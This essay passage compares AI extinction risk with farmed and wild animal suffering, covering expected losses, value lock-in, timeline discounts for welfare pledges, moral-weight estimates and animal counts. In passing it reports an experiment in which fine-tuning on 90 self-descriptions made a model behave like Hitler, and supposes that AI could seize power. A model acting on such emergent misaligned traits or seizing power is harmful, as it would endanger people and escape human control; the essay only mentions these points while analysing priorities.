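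None of this counts animals, because cost-benefit analysis values a reduction in risk by what people would pay for it. An animal advocate would deny that only human lives matter, and including animals changes the comparison a lot. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone, and that people have about 40 years left on average. The expected loss is 400 million deaths, or 16 billion years of human life. Each year, broilers and laying hens together live through about 16 billion years of life, and fish and wild animals would add many more. So the present-lives argument puts AI first only for someone who gives a year of a chicken's suffering much less weight than a lost year of human life. Many people do weigh them that way, though they need a reason for doing so.

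### The argument from irreversibility

80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* argues that civilisation's first priority should be to survive, because as long as it does, "we'll have the chance to solve all our other problems". A country that fails to ban cages this year can still ban them in ten years, but extinction would leave no second attempt, since humans are extremely unlikely to evolve again. It therefore makes sense to start with preventing extinction, which has a deadline.

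This argument doesn't assume an astronomical number of future beings, and it can appeal to people who care mainly about animals. Wild animals suffered from hunger and disease long before farming, and humans are the only species that might one day reduce that suffering. However, the argument depends on AI catastrophe being close. If dangerous AI were fifty years away, a donor could fund hen welfare for the next decade and turn to AI afterwards. The incidents of 2026 and the possible automation of AI research make waiting look much riskier.

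Waiting also harms the hens. A ten-year delay in ending cages would confine about eight successive flocks, or roughly 50 billion birds at today's numbers, and later reforms would not help them. Supporters of the irreversibility argument have to accept that loss in order to protect everything that comes afterwards.

The weakest premise is that the survivors would help animals. Humans already know how to keep hens without cages, yet most of the world's hens are still in them. If a surviving civilisation is as likely to expand animal suffering as to relieve it, survival may not benefit animals on average. But the spread of cage-free farming in the United States shows that people's treatment of animals can improve quickly, and much of that change came from campaigns. If survivors are to help animals, somebody has to keep making the case for them in the meantime, which is a reason to keep funding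 that work alongside AI safety.

Value lock-in is a further difficulty, because people could survive AI and still lose any later chance to help animals. Animal advocates would then have to succeed before values were fixed, during the same few years in which others were trying to prevent human extinction.

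## The case that AI will decide the fate of animals

Some animal advocates think their movement should devote most of its money and time to making transformative AI turn out well, because they believe its arrival will determine nearly everything that happens to animals afterwards. Someone who cares only about animals can hold this view.

These advocates expect little progress without AI. The number of animals on farms keeps growing, vegetarianism has stalled, and alternative protein companies have struggled. Welfare reforms work, but at the present rate they would at best lead to a larger, mostly cage-free farming industry by 2100. Transformative AI could arrive within ten years, before many current campaigns produce results, and change far more than they would. Harris (2025), in *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*, lists some possibilities: AI could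 intensify factory farming, make cultivated meat cheap, help spread wild habitats and the suffering in them, or let people help wild animals on a large scale. Making the better outcomes more likely might do more for animals than a lifetime of campaigning against cages.

Some people who come to the question from AI agree. *Animal welfare concerns are dominated by post-ASI futures* (2025) places most of what matters for animals after the arrival of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), in futures where humans survive. This leaves open what to work on. Suppose AI has a 70% chance of going well for humans and, if it does, a 70% chance of also going well for animals, so that the chance of both is 49%. General alignment work is meant to raise the first probability, while animal-inclusive alignment (aligning AI to goals that give weight to animals' welfare for their own sake) is meant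 to raise the second.

*Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* (2026) argues that risks to humans will probably matter more, because a future full of flourishing humans and almost no animals would be at least 90% as good as one in which animals flourished too. Many animal advocates would reject that figure. The post concedes that animal-specific AI work is neglected and looks tractable. That work also carries a political risk, because if animal advocates persuade AI companies to train in their values, richer groups with less generous aims may demand the same.

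### How the effects could last

Today's work can matter long after AI transforms the world only if something carries its effects forward. Value lock-in could do this through AI training, since current models already help to produce their successors. In *Aligning AI to Animal Welfare*, the animal advocacy organisation Anima International considers what happens once AIs do all of that work. Each generation would then reflect the character of the one that made it, so the handover may be the last chance to influence animal welfare far into the future. Moret, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Alignment* that most alignment proposals largely disregard animals. They propose the modest goal of preventing harm to animals where this does not involve significant costs.

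Companies might also deliberately train models to be indifferent to animals, because customers dislike being lectured about meat. The "AI-pilled" post warns that this could make the models less aligned in other ways. It cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 90 statements about itself, such as that it had moved to Munich at 24 and had a German Shepherd, and the model started acting like Hitler. A model that learns to dismiss animals might also learn something broader, such as deferring to whatever the average American thought in 2026. This is a guess, though experiments could test it.

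Vaintrob and West (2025), in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, doubt that values will carry over so reliably. Developers may switch to new training methods, or remove a pro-animal value that annoys customers, such as one that makes a model refuse to explain how to cook veal. Competition may also matter more than values. Farmers who care about their animals still struggle to compete with cheaper farms, and an AI system that gave up profit for the animals' sake might similarly lose out. Even a value that lasted could end up harming animals. West's example is the Universal Declaration of the Rights of Mother Earth, which restricts changes to any being's genetic structure. If an AI system enforced that restriction forever, nobody could engineer farmed animals to feel less pain.

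Economic replacement could change animals' lives even if no one cared about them. Tractors replaced oxen and the telegraph replaced messenger pigeons, and Vaintrob and West expect some technology to replace farmed animals too. Dickens's *The future will be weirder than that* (2026) finds no plausible future in which transformative AI arrives and factory farming persists. The remaining animals would mostly be ones that people kept for sentimental reasons, above all wild animals. Farming might persist, but if it disappeared for economic reasons, AI would decide the fate of farmed animals and animal advocates would have little influence on the result. Digital minds might also outnumber animals so heavily that animals made up a tiny share of all welfare.

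Laws and treaties can outlast the reasons for them. The US Department of Agriculture buys surplus farm products, which supports farmers' income when demand is weak. Vaintrob and West worry that AI could enforce a rule like this after people had stopped eating meat, so that farms kept running for no one's benefit. An international agreement to protect "historical practices" could have a similar effect. Harris relays a warning that a European ban on cultivated meat could last for decades. Advocates know how to fight bad laws. Vaintrob and West tentatively favour more research on preventing this kind of lock-in, but they know of no concrete project ready for funding.

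### The case for ignoring the far future

Anima International commissioned the review from Vaintrob and West, who usually work on AI. They spent two or three days on it and consider their conclusions tentative. They think AI will probably change almost everything by around 2035, so they doubt that anyone can predict the effects of today's animal work after that. For example, if an AI system seized power, every cage-free pledge and welfare law might suddenly become irrelevant.

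Philosophers call this kind of problem cluelessness: having no good reason to think an action's total long-run effect is good rather than bad. A vast future doesn't by itself make the work worthwhile, because an action might make that future worse instead of better. If a good effect and a bad effect would be equally large, then

$$\text{expected effect} = (\text{chance of good effect} - \text{chance of bad effect}) \times \text{size of effect}$$

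If someone has no reason to think a good long-run effect is more likely than a bad one, the expected effect is zero, however large the future is. Vaintrob and West therefore count long-run effects as about zero unless somebody can give a specific reason to expect them to be good.

Projects that pass this test are hard to find. *Animals in AI-transformed futures* (2026) considers improving the reputation of animal welfare among people in technology. This would help only if AI retained its builders' values and those values did not favour the wrong animals. A project can also achieve its aim but do harm in another way. For instance, safety research could make AI companies complacent.

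Still, "about zero" seems too strong for some of this work. Vaintrob and West think it would probably be good for future AI systems to have more animal-friendly values, which makes a good effect slightly more likely than a bad one. They could answer that today's efforts probably won't affect those systems at all. But anyone who accepts a small chance of success in the future-lives argument for AI safety has reason to accept one here too.

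### How long a pledge would matter

Vaintrob and West are more confident that advocates should discount the value of ordinary animal work in each future year by the chance that the work has become irrelevant by then. A cost-effectiveness model of Anima International's work in Poland had assumed that corporate commitments stay relevant for a median of 37 years. An alternative curve that allows for AI cuts this to 9 years. Vaintrob and West call the curve oversimplified and don't strongly endorse it, but they feel fairly strongly that some such discount is right. They also suggest a cruder rule, which is to ignore any benefits after ten years.

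If the risk were the same every year, a median of 37 years would mean about a 2% chance each year that a pledge stops mattering, and a median of 9 years about a 7% chance. In the Polish model, that would remove roughly three-quarters of a pledge's value. Šimčikas's estimate for hen campaigns would fall by less because he already expected the changes to last only 15 years on average. Adding the yearly risk shortens that to about 8 years and lowers the midpoint of his estimate from 52 hen-years per dollar to about 28.

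The discount most reduces the value of work whose benefits come late. Ahold Delhaize's new cage-free deadline is 2032, three years before Vaintrob and West expect a transformed world. Harris says many corporate campaigns take three to five years to make a difference. Some projects are much faster. A comment on Vaintrob and West's review cites the Shrimp Welfare Project, which provides equipment for stunning shrimp before slaughter and usually has it running six to eight months after a producer signs up. A donor who accepts the discount could therefore keep funding animal welfare but choose faster projects.

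Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy thought the discount was too large. In his reply to the review, he described six possible worlds in 2050 and considered whether McDonald's cage-free policy would still matter in each. The policy would be irrelevant in three of them, where there were no physical humans, people ate entirely different food, or people no longer wanted McDonald's. It would still matter if McDonald's survived a radical transformation, if AGI turned out to be more like the internet, or if nobody built AGI. Bollard saw no obvious reason to think the first three worlds were more likely than the others.

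Even odds give the policy a 50% chance of mattering in 2050. Assuming constant rates, a 37-year median implies about 63%, and a 9-year median about 15%. Dickens's odds are close to the lower figure: a 65% chance that no physical humans remain (mostly because everyone has died), 15% that food is unrecognisable, 15% that there is no AGI, and very little for anything else. Most of this disagreement is about how thoroughly AI will change the world by 2050, so people who agree about the value of a hen's life can still disagree widely about the policy's chance of mattering.

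West replied that even normal-sounding futures would be stranger than Bollard imagined. Companies have used a 40% rise in egg prices as an excuse to drop their cage-free pledges, and an economy run by robots would give them a better excuse. Another commenter, Michael St Jules, noted that AI might make people so rich that they would buy cage-free eggs anyway. The policy would then survive, but the campaign that won it would deserve little credit for its effects in later years.

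### What short timelines leave intact

Some people go further than discounting work outside AI and conclude that it is nearly useless. One reason they give is that aligned AI will end factory farming by itself. But even if AI invented cheap cultivated meat, companies would have to build the plants, governments would have to permit the product and shoppers would have to want it. Meat companies would also use AI to defend their business. And if AI did end factory farming in five years, the animals alive before then would still benefit from better conditions.

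The possibility that AI kills everyone also reduces the value of animal welfare work less than it seems to. Someone who puts the risk at 10% still thinks there is a 90% chance it won't happen, and reforms that take effect before a catastrophe help animals either way. Waiting to see what AI does also has drawbacks, because experienced staff leave and organisations close in the meantime. Some knowledge, such as what causes chickens to suffer, will probably remain useful whatever happens.

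Deep uncertainty about the future weakens the case for much AI work too. Predictions of total transformation have been wrong before. In 1951 Bertrand Russell wrote that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end with human extinction, a collapse into barbarism or a single world government. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy and conventional weapons still mattered after the atomic bomb.

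These replies show that animal work keeps some of its value, but AI work could still do more good per dollar. Near-term wins may also have lasting effects that the discount misses. *How I'm Thinking About the Next 3 Years* (2026) suggests that these wins can attract people, strengthen the movement's credibility and set cultural precedents that outlast the transition. Harris worries that chasing only quick results could make it less likely that factory farming is abolished before transformative AI arrives. Harris thinks abolition matters far more in the long run than reducing suffering over the next few years.

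### Whether to fund animal-inclusive or general alignment

A donor who wants to help animals through AI still has to choose between animal-inclusive alignment and alignment in general. Dickens (2026), in *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general*, compares them. General alignment here means being able to give a superintelligent system any goal at all without it killing everyone. If nobody can do that, it doesn't help to know which goal would be good for animals. And if an aligned AI would treat animals well by default, animal-inclusive work is unnecessary. The main inputs are:

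- Humanity has a 12% chance of solving alignment.
- An aligned AI has a 70% chance of being good for animals by default.
- Animal-inclusive alignment is 3 to 30 times cheaper to solve than general alignment.
- Each dollar spent on it does the work of 1 to 10 dollars, because early work attracts more people to the field. General alignment gets no such bonus, since it is already well known.
- If an aligned AI is bad for animals, the outcome is only 1% to 10% as bad as the good outcome is good.

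The 12% comes from comparing likely spending with a cost of somewhere between $1 billion and $1 trillion, but most of the other inputs are intuitions. The ranges for cost and field-building have averages of about 12 and 4, if they are lognormal (symmetrical on a logarithmic scale). Multiplying these by the chance that animal-inclusive work turns out to be both usable and necessary gives

$$\underbrace{12}_{\text{times cheaper}} \times \underbrace{4}_{\text{field-building}} \times \underbrace{0.12}_{\text{alignment solved}} \times \underbrace{0.3}_{\text{not good by default}} \approx 1.7$$

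This matches Dickens's result that a dollar spent on animal-inclusive alignment makes 1.7 times as much useful progress as one spent on general alignment (90% range 0.22 to 5.1). To compare the benefits for animals, Dickens also counts the cases in which aligned AI helps them by default as a benefit of general alignment. If a good outcome counts as 1, solving general alignment is worth about 0.69 to animals on average, and turning a bad outcome into a good one is worth about 1.04. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.04/0.69 gives roughly Dickens's second ratio, 2.7 (range 0.34 to 7.9).

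Both ranges include 1, so either kind of work could be better. Without the field-building bonus, general alignment becomes 1.5 times as good for animals. The same arithmetic shows what other changes would do:

| Change to Dickens's inputs | Benefit to animals per dollar, animal-inclusive relative to general alignment |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 |
| No field-building bonus | 0.7 |
| 90% chance that aligned AI is good for animals by default | 0.7 |
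| 20% chance of solving alignment | 4.4 |
| Bad outcome as bad as the good one is good | 9 |

Dickens's biggest uncertainty is how bad the bad outcome would be. If wild animal suffering filled the universe, he says, it could reasonably be 100 or more times as bad as a "normal good" future is good. With a 30% chance of a bad outcome, aligned AI would harm animals on average if that outcome were more than about 2.3 times as bad as the good outcome is good. General alignment work would then hurt animals, unless misaligned AI would be even worse for them. The model excludes that possibility because it counts misaligned AI as neither good nor bad for animals. Dickens thinks misaligned AI would most likely be better for animals than the present, because it would end wild animal suffering by wiping out wild animals, but accepts that it could also greatly increase suffering.

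The comparison also excludes benefits to humans. Including them would strengthen the case for general alignment. Dickens's first choice is to campaign for a pause on building superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. Dickens already rated this above further alignment research, and now also rates it above animal-inclusive alignment, because that doesn't come out dramatically better than general alignment in the model. The model does not test whether a pause campaign would work.

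## How much an animal's suffering counts against a human's

The argument from people alive today compared 16 billion years of human life with 16 billion years of chicken life, but did not establish how much a year of one counts against a year of the other. A moral weight is a number that converts between the two. It combines three judgements: how likely the animal is to feel anything, how intense its feelings can get, and whether equal feelings matter equally regardless of who has them.

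$$\text{moral weight} = \text{probability of sentience} \times \text{welfare range if sentient} \times \text{status}$$

An animal's welfare range is the difference between the best and worst it can feel at a given moment, as a fraction of the human range. Its status is the weight someone gives its welfare relative to an equal amount of human welfare, which is 1 if they think welfare counts the same in any species and less than 1 if they think it counts for more in a human.

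The most influential estimates come from the Moral Weight Project, which the philosopher Bob Fischer led at Rethink Priorities from 2021 to 2023. (Luke Muehlhauser had written about the question in 2017 and 2018, in what the second piece called "preliminary thoughts", according to EA Forum's *Moral weight*, an index of writing on the subject.) The project's median for a chicken is 0.332, which already allows for the chance that chickens feel nothing. Since it puts the probability of sentience at about 0.90, the range for a sentient chicken must be about 0.37. With equal status, that gives

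$$0.90 \times 0.37 \times 1 \approx 0.33$$

This means that a chicken's strongest feelings are about a third as intense as a human's at a given moment, not that three chickens are worth one person. A broiler also lives only 45 days, compared with perhaps 80 years for a person, so it takes about 2,000 broilers to have as much total capacity for welfare as one human.

The value of a reform also depends on how far it moves the animal along its welfare range. In an illustration from Rethink Priorities, a caged hen is halfway to the worst she can feel and a cage-free hen is a quarter of the way there. At a weight of 0.33, each year out of the cage is then worth 0.25 × 0.33 ≈ 0.083 years of healthy human life, or about 30 days. Twelve hens would have to spend a year out of their cages to match one healthy human year. This assumes that pain and pleasure each take up half of the range in both species.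 If nearly all of a chicken's range were pain, a year out of the cage would be worth almost twice as much.

### How Rethink Priorities built its figures

No instrument measures how much a chicken's pain hurts, so the team started from what pleasure and pain might be for. These feelings may signal what is good or bad for an animal, let it compare very different options, or help it learn. If so, animals with more complex thinking, decisions and emotions might also have more intense feelings. The team searched the scientific literature for evidence of more than 90 traits in 11 farmed species, including reversal learning, the ability to stop a behaviour that no longer brings a reward and switch to another.

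Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* explains how the team turned these traits into numbers. Reviewers judged how likely each species was to have each trait. "Likely yes", for example, meant a probability of 75% to 100%. If they found no evidence either way, the trait counted as absent. A program then simulated each species 10,000 times, drawing every trait as present or absent, and fed the results into eight models.

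The simplest models add up an animal's traits and divide by the human total, on the assumption that humans have every trait. Another model cubes both totals before dividing, which lowers the score of any animal with few traits. A third divides traits connected with pleasure and pain by traits connected with cognition, so an animal with a simpler mind can be scored as feeling more than a human. A ninth model uses only the number of neurons. The team gave all nine models equal weight and multiplied the result by the probability that the animal is sentient.

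| Animal | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Bee | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |
| Black soldier fly | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 |

These ranges are very wide, and Duffy notes that they don't include uncertainty about the method itself. The bottom of the chicken's range comes from the neuron model. Without that model, the 5th percentile rises from 0.002 to 0.086, while the median rises only to 0.368. The low end therefore depends much more on which models are included than on what researchers have learned about chickens.

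The bee's ranking above the salmon is probably an artefact. Rethink Priorities also finds it implausible, but kept it because it knew of no principled way to adjust the result. The ranking may be partly due to the project having no earlier estimate of the probability that salmon are sentient, so it started from the figure for crabs.

Rethink Priorities calls all these numbers placeholders. It is more confident that humans and farmed vertebrates have welfare ranges within a factor of ten of each other. But it puts its confidence in this at only 65%, even assuming that the animals are sentient and that only pleasure and pain matter.

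### What the 2024 book changed

Fischer then edited a book from the project, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, which presents its results as "tentative" and "proof-of-concept". In *New Open Access Book* (2024), Fischer says the book uses the same basic method and finds, in short, that many farmed animals can probably have pains that "aren't that much less intense" than the worst human ones.

The book combines three models instead of nine. A simple count of traits gets 60% of the weight, a model based on the nervous system gets 30%, and an "equality" model, which gives every sentient animal the full human range, gets 10%. The team had left the equality model out in 2023 because critics could say it biased the results in favour of animals.

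In the book, the chicken's figure rises to 0.40 and the pig's falls to 0.44, which are small changes given the uncertainty. The figures for smaller animals change much more proportionally, from 0.013 to 0.073 for the black soldier fly and from 0.031 to 0.08 for shrimp. The equality model has 10% of the weight and the book gives shrimp a 40% probability of sentience, so that model alone would contribute 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, half of the shrimp's figure. Reducing the model's weight to 1% would make the figure much lower for shrimp but only slightly lower for chickens.

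Rethink Priorities has not published new figures since. In July 2025 Fischer wrote that the organization now stands behind only what is in the book, and that people should focus on the orders of magnitude, not the precise numbers. He was replying to *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants* (Grilo 2025), which had applied the 2023 method to bacteria. Fischer objected that the models were not designed for organisms so unlikely to be sentient.

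Laing (2025) argues in *Do we need a new Moral Weights Project?* that the movement relies too heavily on one piece of research. Laing wants a new team that includes people sceptical of animal sentience, and points out that animal welfare campaigners led the original project. Fischer welcomed other approaches but would prefer one large collaboration to rival teams. He said the project had not been updated because it lacked funding.

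### Whether the traits measure intensity

Having more of the traits on the list may not make an animal's pain worse. For example, a person with a good sense of direction does not suffer more from toothache than someone who always gets lost. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* adds to this worry because it reports that many of the traits researchers know least about are emotional ones, which seem most relevant to how bad pain feels.

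In *Welfare comparisons within and across species*, the philosopher Heather Browning raises a problem with judging pain by an animal's reactions. Suppose a hen and a pig both react strongly to an injury. They might feel the same pain, or one species might react more strongly to a milder pain. There is no established method for determining which explanation is correct.

Grilo objects that the scoring makes very small welfare ranges almost impossible. One model gives 37 traits equal weight. A trait reviewers judge "likely absent" still gets an average 12.5% chance of being present, so it alone adds 0.125/37, or about 0.3% of the human range, however simple the organism. Laing makes a similar complaint about the scoring in general.

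Rethink Priorities replies that every trait on its list bears on intensity under some reasonable theory, and that there is no independent measure for deciding which to drop. Treating unknown traits as absent also lowers the figures. It accepts that reviewers found suspiciously few traits that animals clearly lack, and thinks a discount of 25% to 50% might be fair for that reason, which would lower the chicken's figure to between 0.17 and 0.25, but it considers a 90% discount unreasonable.

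This seems a fair defence of the chicken's rough position, since chickens are vertebrates and there is a good deal of evidence about them. It is a weaker defence for shrimp and insects. In *Discussions of (p)sentience of small animals miss the point* (2026), Jim Buhler argues that showing a small animal is probably sentient is not enough, because its welfare range could still be so tiny that even vast numbers would hardly matter. Derek Shiller of Rethink Priorities answered that we don't need positive evidence of a larger range, only a reasonable starting probability that the range is not too small and no significant evidence against it. They disagree about what to assume when there is almost no evidence, and counting more traits won't settle that.

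### Counting neurons instead

A chicken has about 220 million neurons and a human about 86 billion. If welfare ranges were proportional to neuron counts, a chicken's would be 0.0026 times a human's, or 0.0023 after multiplying by the probability that chickens are sentient. The Moral Weight Project's median is over 140 times higher.

Brian Tomasik's essay *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, on the site Reducing Suffering, gives reasons for and against giving more weight to the suffering of animals with bigger brains. Bigger brains do more of whatever computation makes feelings matter, and if size counted for nothing, even a small chance that bacteria are sentient would seem to give them absurd importance. On the other hand, an animal acts as a single unit however many neurons contribute to its decision, and people may care about the pain of the whole animal rather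 than its parts.

A simple neuron count also includes many neurons that have little to do with feeling. Humans use many of theirs for language, planning and arithmetic, and it is hard to see why those should make a burn hurt more. This is a good reason not to rely on neuron counts alone, though it doesn't show that brain size is irrelevant.

Grilo suggests a compromise for any animal with neurons: multiply the neuron ratio by the 2023 median and take the square root. For a chicken,

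$$\sqrt{0.00256 \times 0.332} \approx 0.029$$

Grilo also found that raising the neuron ratio to the power 0.19 closely reproduces the book's figures. Under this rule, an animal needs roughly 200,000 times as many neurons to have ten times the welfare range. People who believe brain size matters a lot will think welfare range should rise much faster with neuron count.

### Other goods and human status

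The project assumes hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly. Many philosophers reject this view. One commenter on the 2023 results argued that people also care about freedom, achievement, love and life itself. If these make up most of human welfare and chickens have none of them, the figure for chickens is far too high.

Rethink Priorities thinks that giving up hedonism should cut the figures by about two-thirds and not much more, because pleasure and pain are a large part of welfare on almost any view. That would lower the chicken's figure to 0.11. Fischer added that even if other goods made the human range 100 times larger, corporate campaigns would still look very good in many calculations. But the two-thirds limit is hard to defend against people who value life for its own sake, as many who want to prevent extinction do. They might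 accept that a chicken's pain is nearly as intense as a person's and still think that saving a human life matters vastly more.

Others accept the welfare ranges but think human welfare has a special status, which changes only the last term of the formula. If a unit of human welfare counts ten times as much as the same unit in a chicken, the chicken's weight falls from 0.33 to 0.033. If every human interest outranks every animal interest, no number of chickens can outweigh one human's interests.

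Rethink Priorities says it is very hard to defend the view that human suffering counts more because humans have a higher moral status. Supporters have to say what gives humans that status. Basing it on intelligence would imply that a newborn baby's pain matters less than that of an adult pig, which is more capable, and few people believe this. Basing it on species membership avoids that problem but looks like a preference for one's own group. The view is still widespread, and data about animals cannot refute it.

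Višak (2022) argues instead that species with different cognitive abilities all have the same capacity for welfare. A chicken's suffering would then count about 0.9 times as much as a human's, and it would be below 1 only because of doubt about whether chickens are sentient.

### Views that put the worst suffering first

Some people believe that preventing extreme suffering comes before everything else, so no amount of mild discomfort or happiness can outweigh an hour of agony. On this view, it makes little sense to use a single number for how much a chicken's suffering counts against a human's, because the comparison depends on whether chickens can feel pain that extreme.

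Suppose the worst pain a chicken can feel is 37% as intense as the worst human pain. If the threshold for extreme suffering is half of the human maximum, no chicken reaches it, and the chicken's weight is zero. If the threshold is a quarter of the maximum, some chickens reach it, and an hour of their agony might count about as much as an hour of a person's, so the weight could be close to 0.9. A commenter on Laing's post proposed studying whether invertebrates can feel pain so overwhelming that they would take incredible risks to escape it. For people who hold this view, the answer would be more useful than a better estimate of the average.

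Milder versions give suffering extra weight. Tomasik imagines Jim, who has a fairly painless childhood, then dies of cancer at 23 after several months of illness. One person might judge that Jim's life contained ten times more happiness than suffering, and another might judge the reverse. The second person should give more weight than the first to relieving a hen's suffering relative to adding a year of healthy human life, but not relative to relieving a cancer patient's pain.

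### The two envelopes problem

Averaging over theories can give different answers depending on which species one holds fixed. In one of Tomasik's examples, someone gives a 50% chance to a chicken counting two-thirds as much as a human and a 50% chance to it counting one-tenth as much. With the human fixed at 1, the chicken's average is

$$0.5 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{10} \approx 0.38$$

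If the chicken is fixed at 1 instead, the human counts for either 1.5 or 10, which averages 5.75, so the chicken is worth 1/5.75 ≈ 0.17 of a human. That is less than half the figure the same beliefs gave with the human fixed. The gap grows when the theories are further apart. An even split between the 2023 median and the plain neuron ratio gives a chicken 0.17 with the human fixed, but only 0.005 with the chicken fixed.

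The name comes from a puzzle about two envelopes, one of which holds twice as much money as the other. Whichever envelope you pick, the other seems to be worth 25% more on average, because it contains either half or double your amount. You would apparently always gain by switching, which is absurd.

Shiller (2024), in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, argues for holding the human's figure fixed when averaging. People know from experience how bad a migraine feels, and learning the truth about chickens would not change how much it hurts. Only the chicken's figure is uncertain, so only that figure should vary. St Jules (2024), in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, reached a similar answer after being sceptical of such comparisons until around December 2023.

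Shiller's reply works if there is a fact about how intense a chicken's pain is and the theories are guesses at it. Tomasik agrees that averaging is fine for factual uncertainty, but he worries about people who know the relevant facts and still can't decide how much to care about small brains. Each of their moral views has its own scale, and there is no neutral scale for combining them. He prefers to imagine the views as factions in a parliament, which bargain and divide the money between their favourite projects. Shiller acknowledges that the project has a problem if welfare ranges are not a matter of fact, but he thinks the problem lies in its foundations, not its averaging.

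### When the result seems unbelievable

Many people find the figures too high to believe. After the 2023 results came out, Nuño Sempere combined them with a prior, meaning the estimate one would have made before seeing them. Fischer replied that people should basically ignore their priors about animals' welfare ranges. He thinks these priors usually express how much someone cares about chickens rather than how intensely chickens feel, and that they are probably biased as well.

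Fischer is right that the two are easy to confuse. He has said that "moral weights" was a bad name for the project, since its figures are estimates of intensity and become moral weights only with many contentious assumptions. But ignoring priors altogether goes too far when the method has no other outside check. The researchers used their own sense of what is plausible when they judged that bees should not rank above salmon. A reader who thinks 0.33 is too high for a chicken has some reason to lower it, though perhaps not by a factor of 100.

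### How far the chicken's figure can move

The table shows a chicken's weight on each view. The last column uses Rethink Priorities' illustration, in which leaving the cage moves a hen from halfway towards her worst possible welfare to a quarter of the way.

| View | Chicken's weight | Hens uncaged for a year to match one healthy human year |
|---|---|---|
| Same capacity for welfare in all species (Višak) | 0.9 | 4 |
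| *Weighing Animal Welfare* | 0.40 | 10 |
| Rethink Priorities' 2023 median | 0.33 | 12 |
| 2023 median, less 25% to 50% for missing negative evidence | 0.17 to 0.25 | 16 to 24 |
| 2023 median, less two-thirds for goods other than pleasure | 0.11 | 36 |
| 2023 median, with human welfare counting ten times as much | 0.033 | 120 |
| Compromise with neuron counts (Grilo) | 0.029 | 140 |
| Neuron count alone | 0.0023 | 1,700 |
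| Human interests always come first | 0 | No number is enough |
| Extreme suffering comes first | 0 to 0.9 | Depends on the threshold |

These differences can reverse a comparison between farming and AI risk. Suppose all broilers and laying hens are as badly off as the caged hen in the illustration. At a weight of 0.33, six years of chicken farming would be as bad as the expected loss of human life from a 5% chance that AI kills everyone. At a weight of 0.0023, matching that loss would take almost 900 years.

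## Whether the numbers of fish, shrimp and insects settle the comparison

Farms kill more fish than chickens each year and more shrimp than fish, and they may soon kill more insects than shrimp. Even if each of these animals counts for very little, the totals might be large enough to outweigh AI catastrophe. The same reasoning applies to soil mites and worms, which are so numerous that they could outweigh all other animals combined.

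### How many there are

Official statistics record fish by weight, so researchers estimate numbers by dividing the tonnage of each species by the typical weight of one animal. Fishcount, a project that does this, estimates that farms slaughtered 130 billion fish in 2022. Romero Waldhorn and Autric's *Shrimp production* estimates that farms kill 440 billion shrimps a year. Fishcount estimates 230 to 780 billion for farmed shrimps and prawns, plus 82 to 170 billion crayfish, crabs and lobsters. These numbers are probably higher now, since WeAreAquaculture's *Aquaculture production passes 100 million tonnes for first time, says FAO* (2026) reports record output for 2024.

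The insect figures are much less certain. Rethink Priorities estimates that farms kill 472 billion black soldier fly larvae and mealworms a year, and that the number could reach 4.9 trillion by 2033. That forecast now looks high. Rethink Priorities' *Investments into insect farming* found that companies accounting for 37% of the industry's investment had failed or were struggling, and Mother Jones (2026) reports that the industry cannot compete with ordinary meat.

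People also catch 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish a year, according to Fishcount, and use about half of them for fishmeal and oil. They catch about 25 trillion wild shrimps, of which Fishcount attributes 19 trillion to one tiny species, the Akiami paste shrimp.

Nobody has a good count of wild insects. A common guess is about 10<sup>19</sup> alive at once, but the true number could easily be ten times lower. For soil animals, *Saving human lives cheaply is the most cost-effective way* (Grilo 2025) uses densities of roughly 1 million per square metre on farmland and 5 million on wild land. About 98% of these are nematodes, mostly microscopic worms. At those densities, the world's 130 trillion square metres of ice-free land would hold between 10<sup>20</sup> and 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> soil animals.

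| Animals | Killed or caught per year | Alive at any time |
|---|---|---|
| Farmed fish | 130 billion (86 to 180 billion) | 223 billion (180 to 265 billion) |
| Farmed shrimps | 440 billion (300 to 620 billion) | 230 billion (150 to 370 billion) |
| Farmed black soldier flies and mealworms | 472 billion (51 billion to 2.6 trillion) | 38 billion (4 to 255 billion) |
| Wild-caught fish | 1.1 to 2.2 trillion | |
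| Wild-caught shrimps | 25 trillion (5 to 85 trillion) | |
| Wild insects | | Perhaps 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Soil animals | | 10<sup>20</sup> to 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> |

### Whether they feel anything

The evidence for pain is strongest in fish. When researchers injected acid into the lips of trout, the fish rubbed their lips on gravel and stopped eating for hours, and morphine reduced the rubbing. Sceptics reply that fish lack a neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain, which some neuroscientists think is necessary for pain. *Towards ‘humane’ shrimp slaughter* cites a 2012 statement that deeper brain structures can be enough for consciousness.

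In 2021 the philosopher Jonathan Birch led a review for the UK government that covered decapod crustaceans, the group that includes crabs, lobsters and shrimps. The reviewers looked for eight things:

- receptors that detect harm
- brain regions that combine information from different senses
- nerve pathways connecting the two
- responses to harm that change under anaesthetics or painkillers
- trade-offs between avoiding harm and getting something the animal wants
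- flexible ways of protecting itself, such as tending a wound
- learning to associate a signal with harm
- signs that an injured animal values pain relief

They found strong evidence of sentience in crabs and substantial evidence in some lobsters and crayfish. For penaeid shrimps, the family that includes the main farmed species, they were highly confident only that the animals have harm receptors, and moderately confident that anaesthetics affect their responses to harm. Blary and colleagues give the resulting grade as "sentience unknown" and explain that scientists have studied these shrimps very little. Some evidence comes from a related animal, the glass prawn, which grooms an antenna for a long time after researchers apply an irritant to it. The UK recognised all decapods as sentient in 2022, as a precaution in the case of shrimps.

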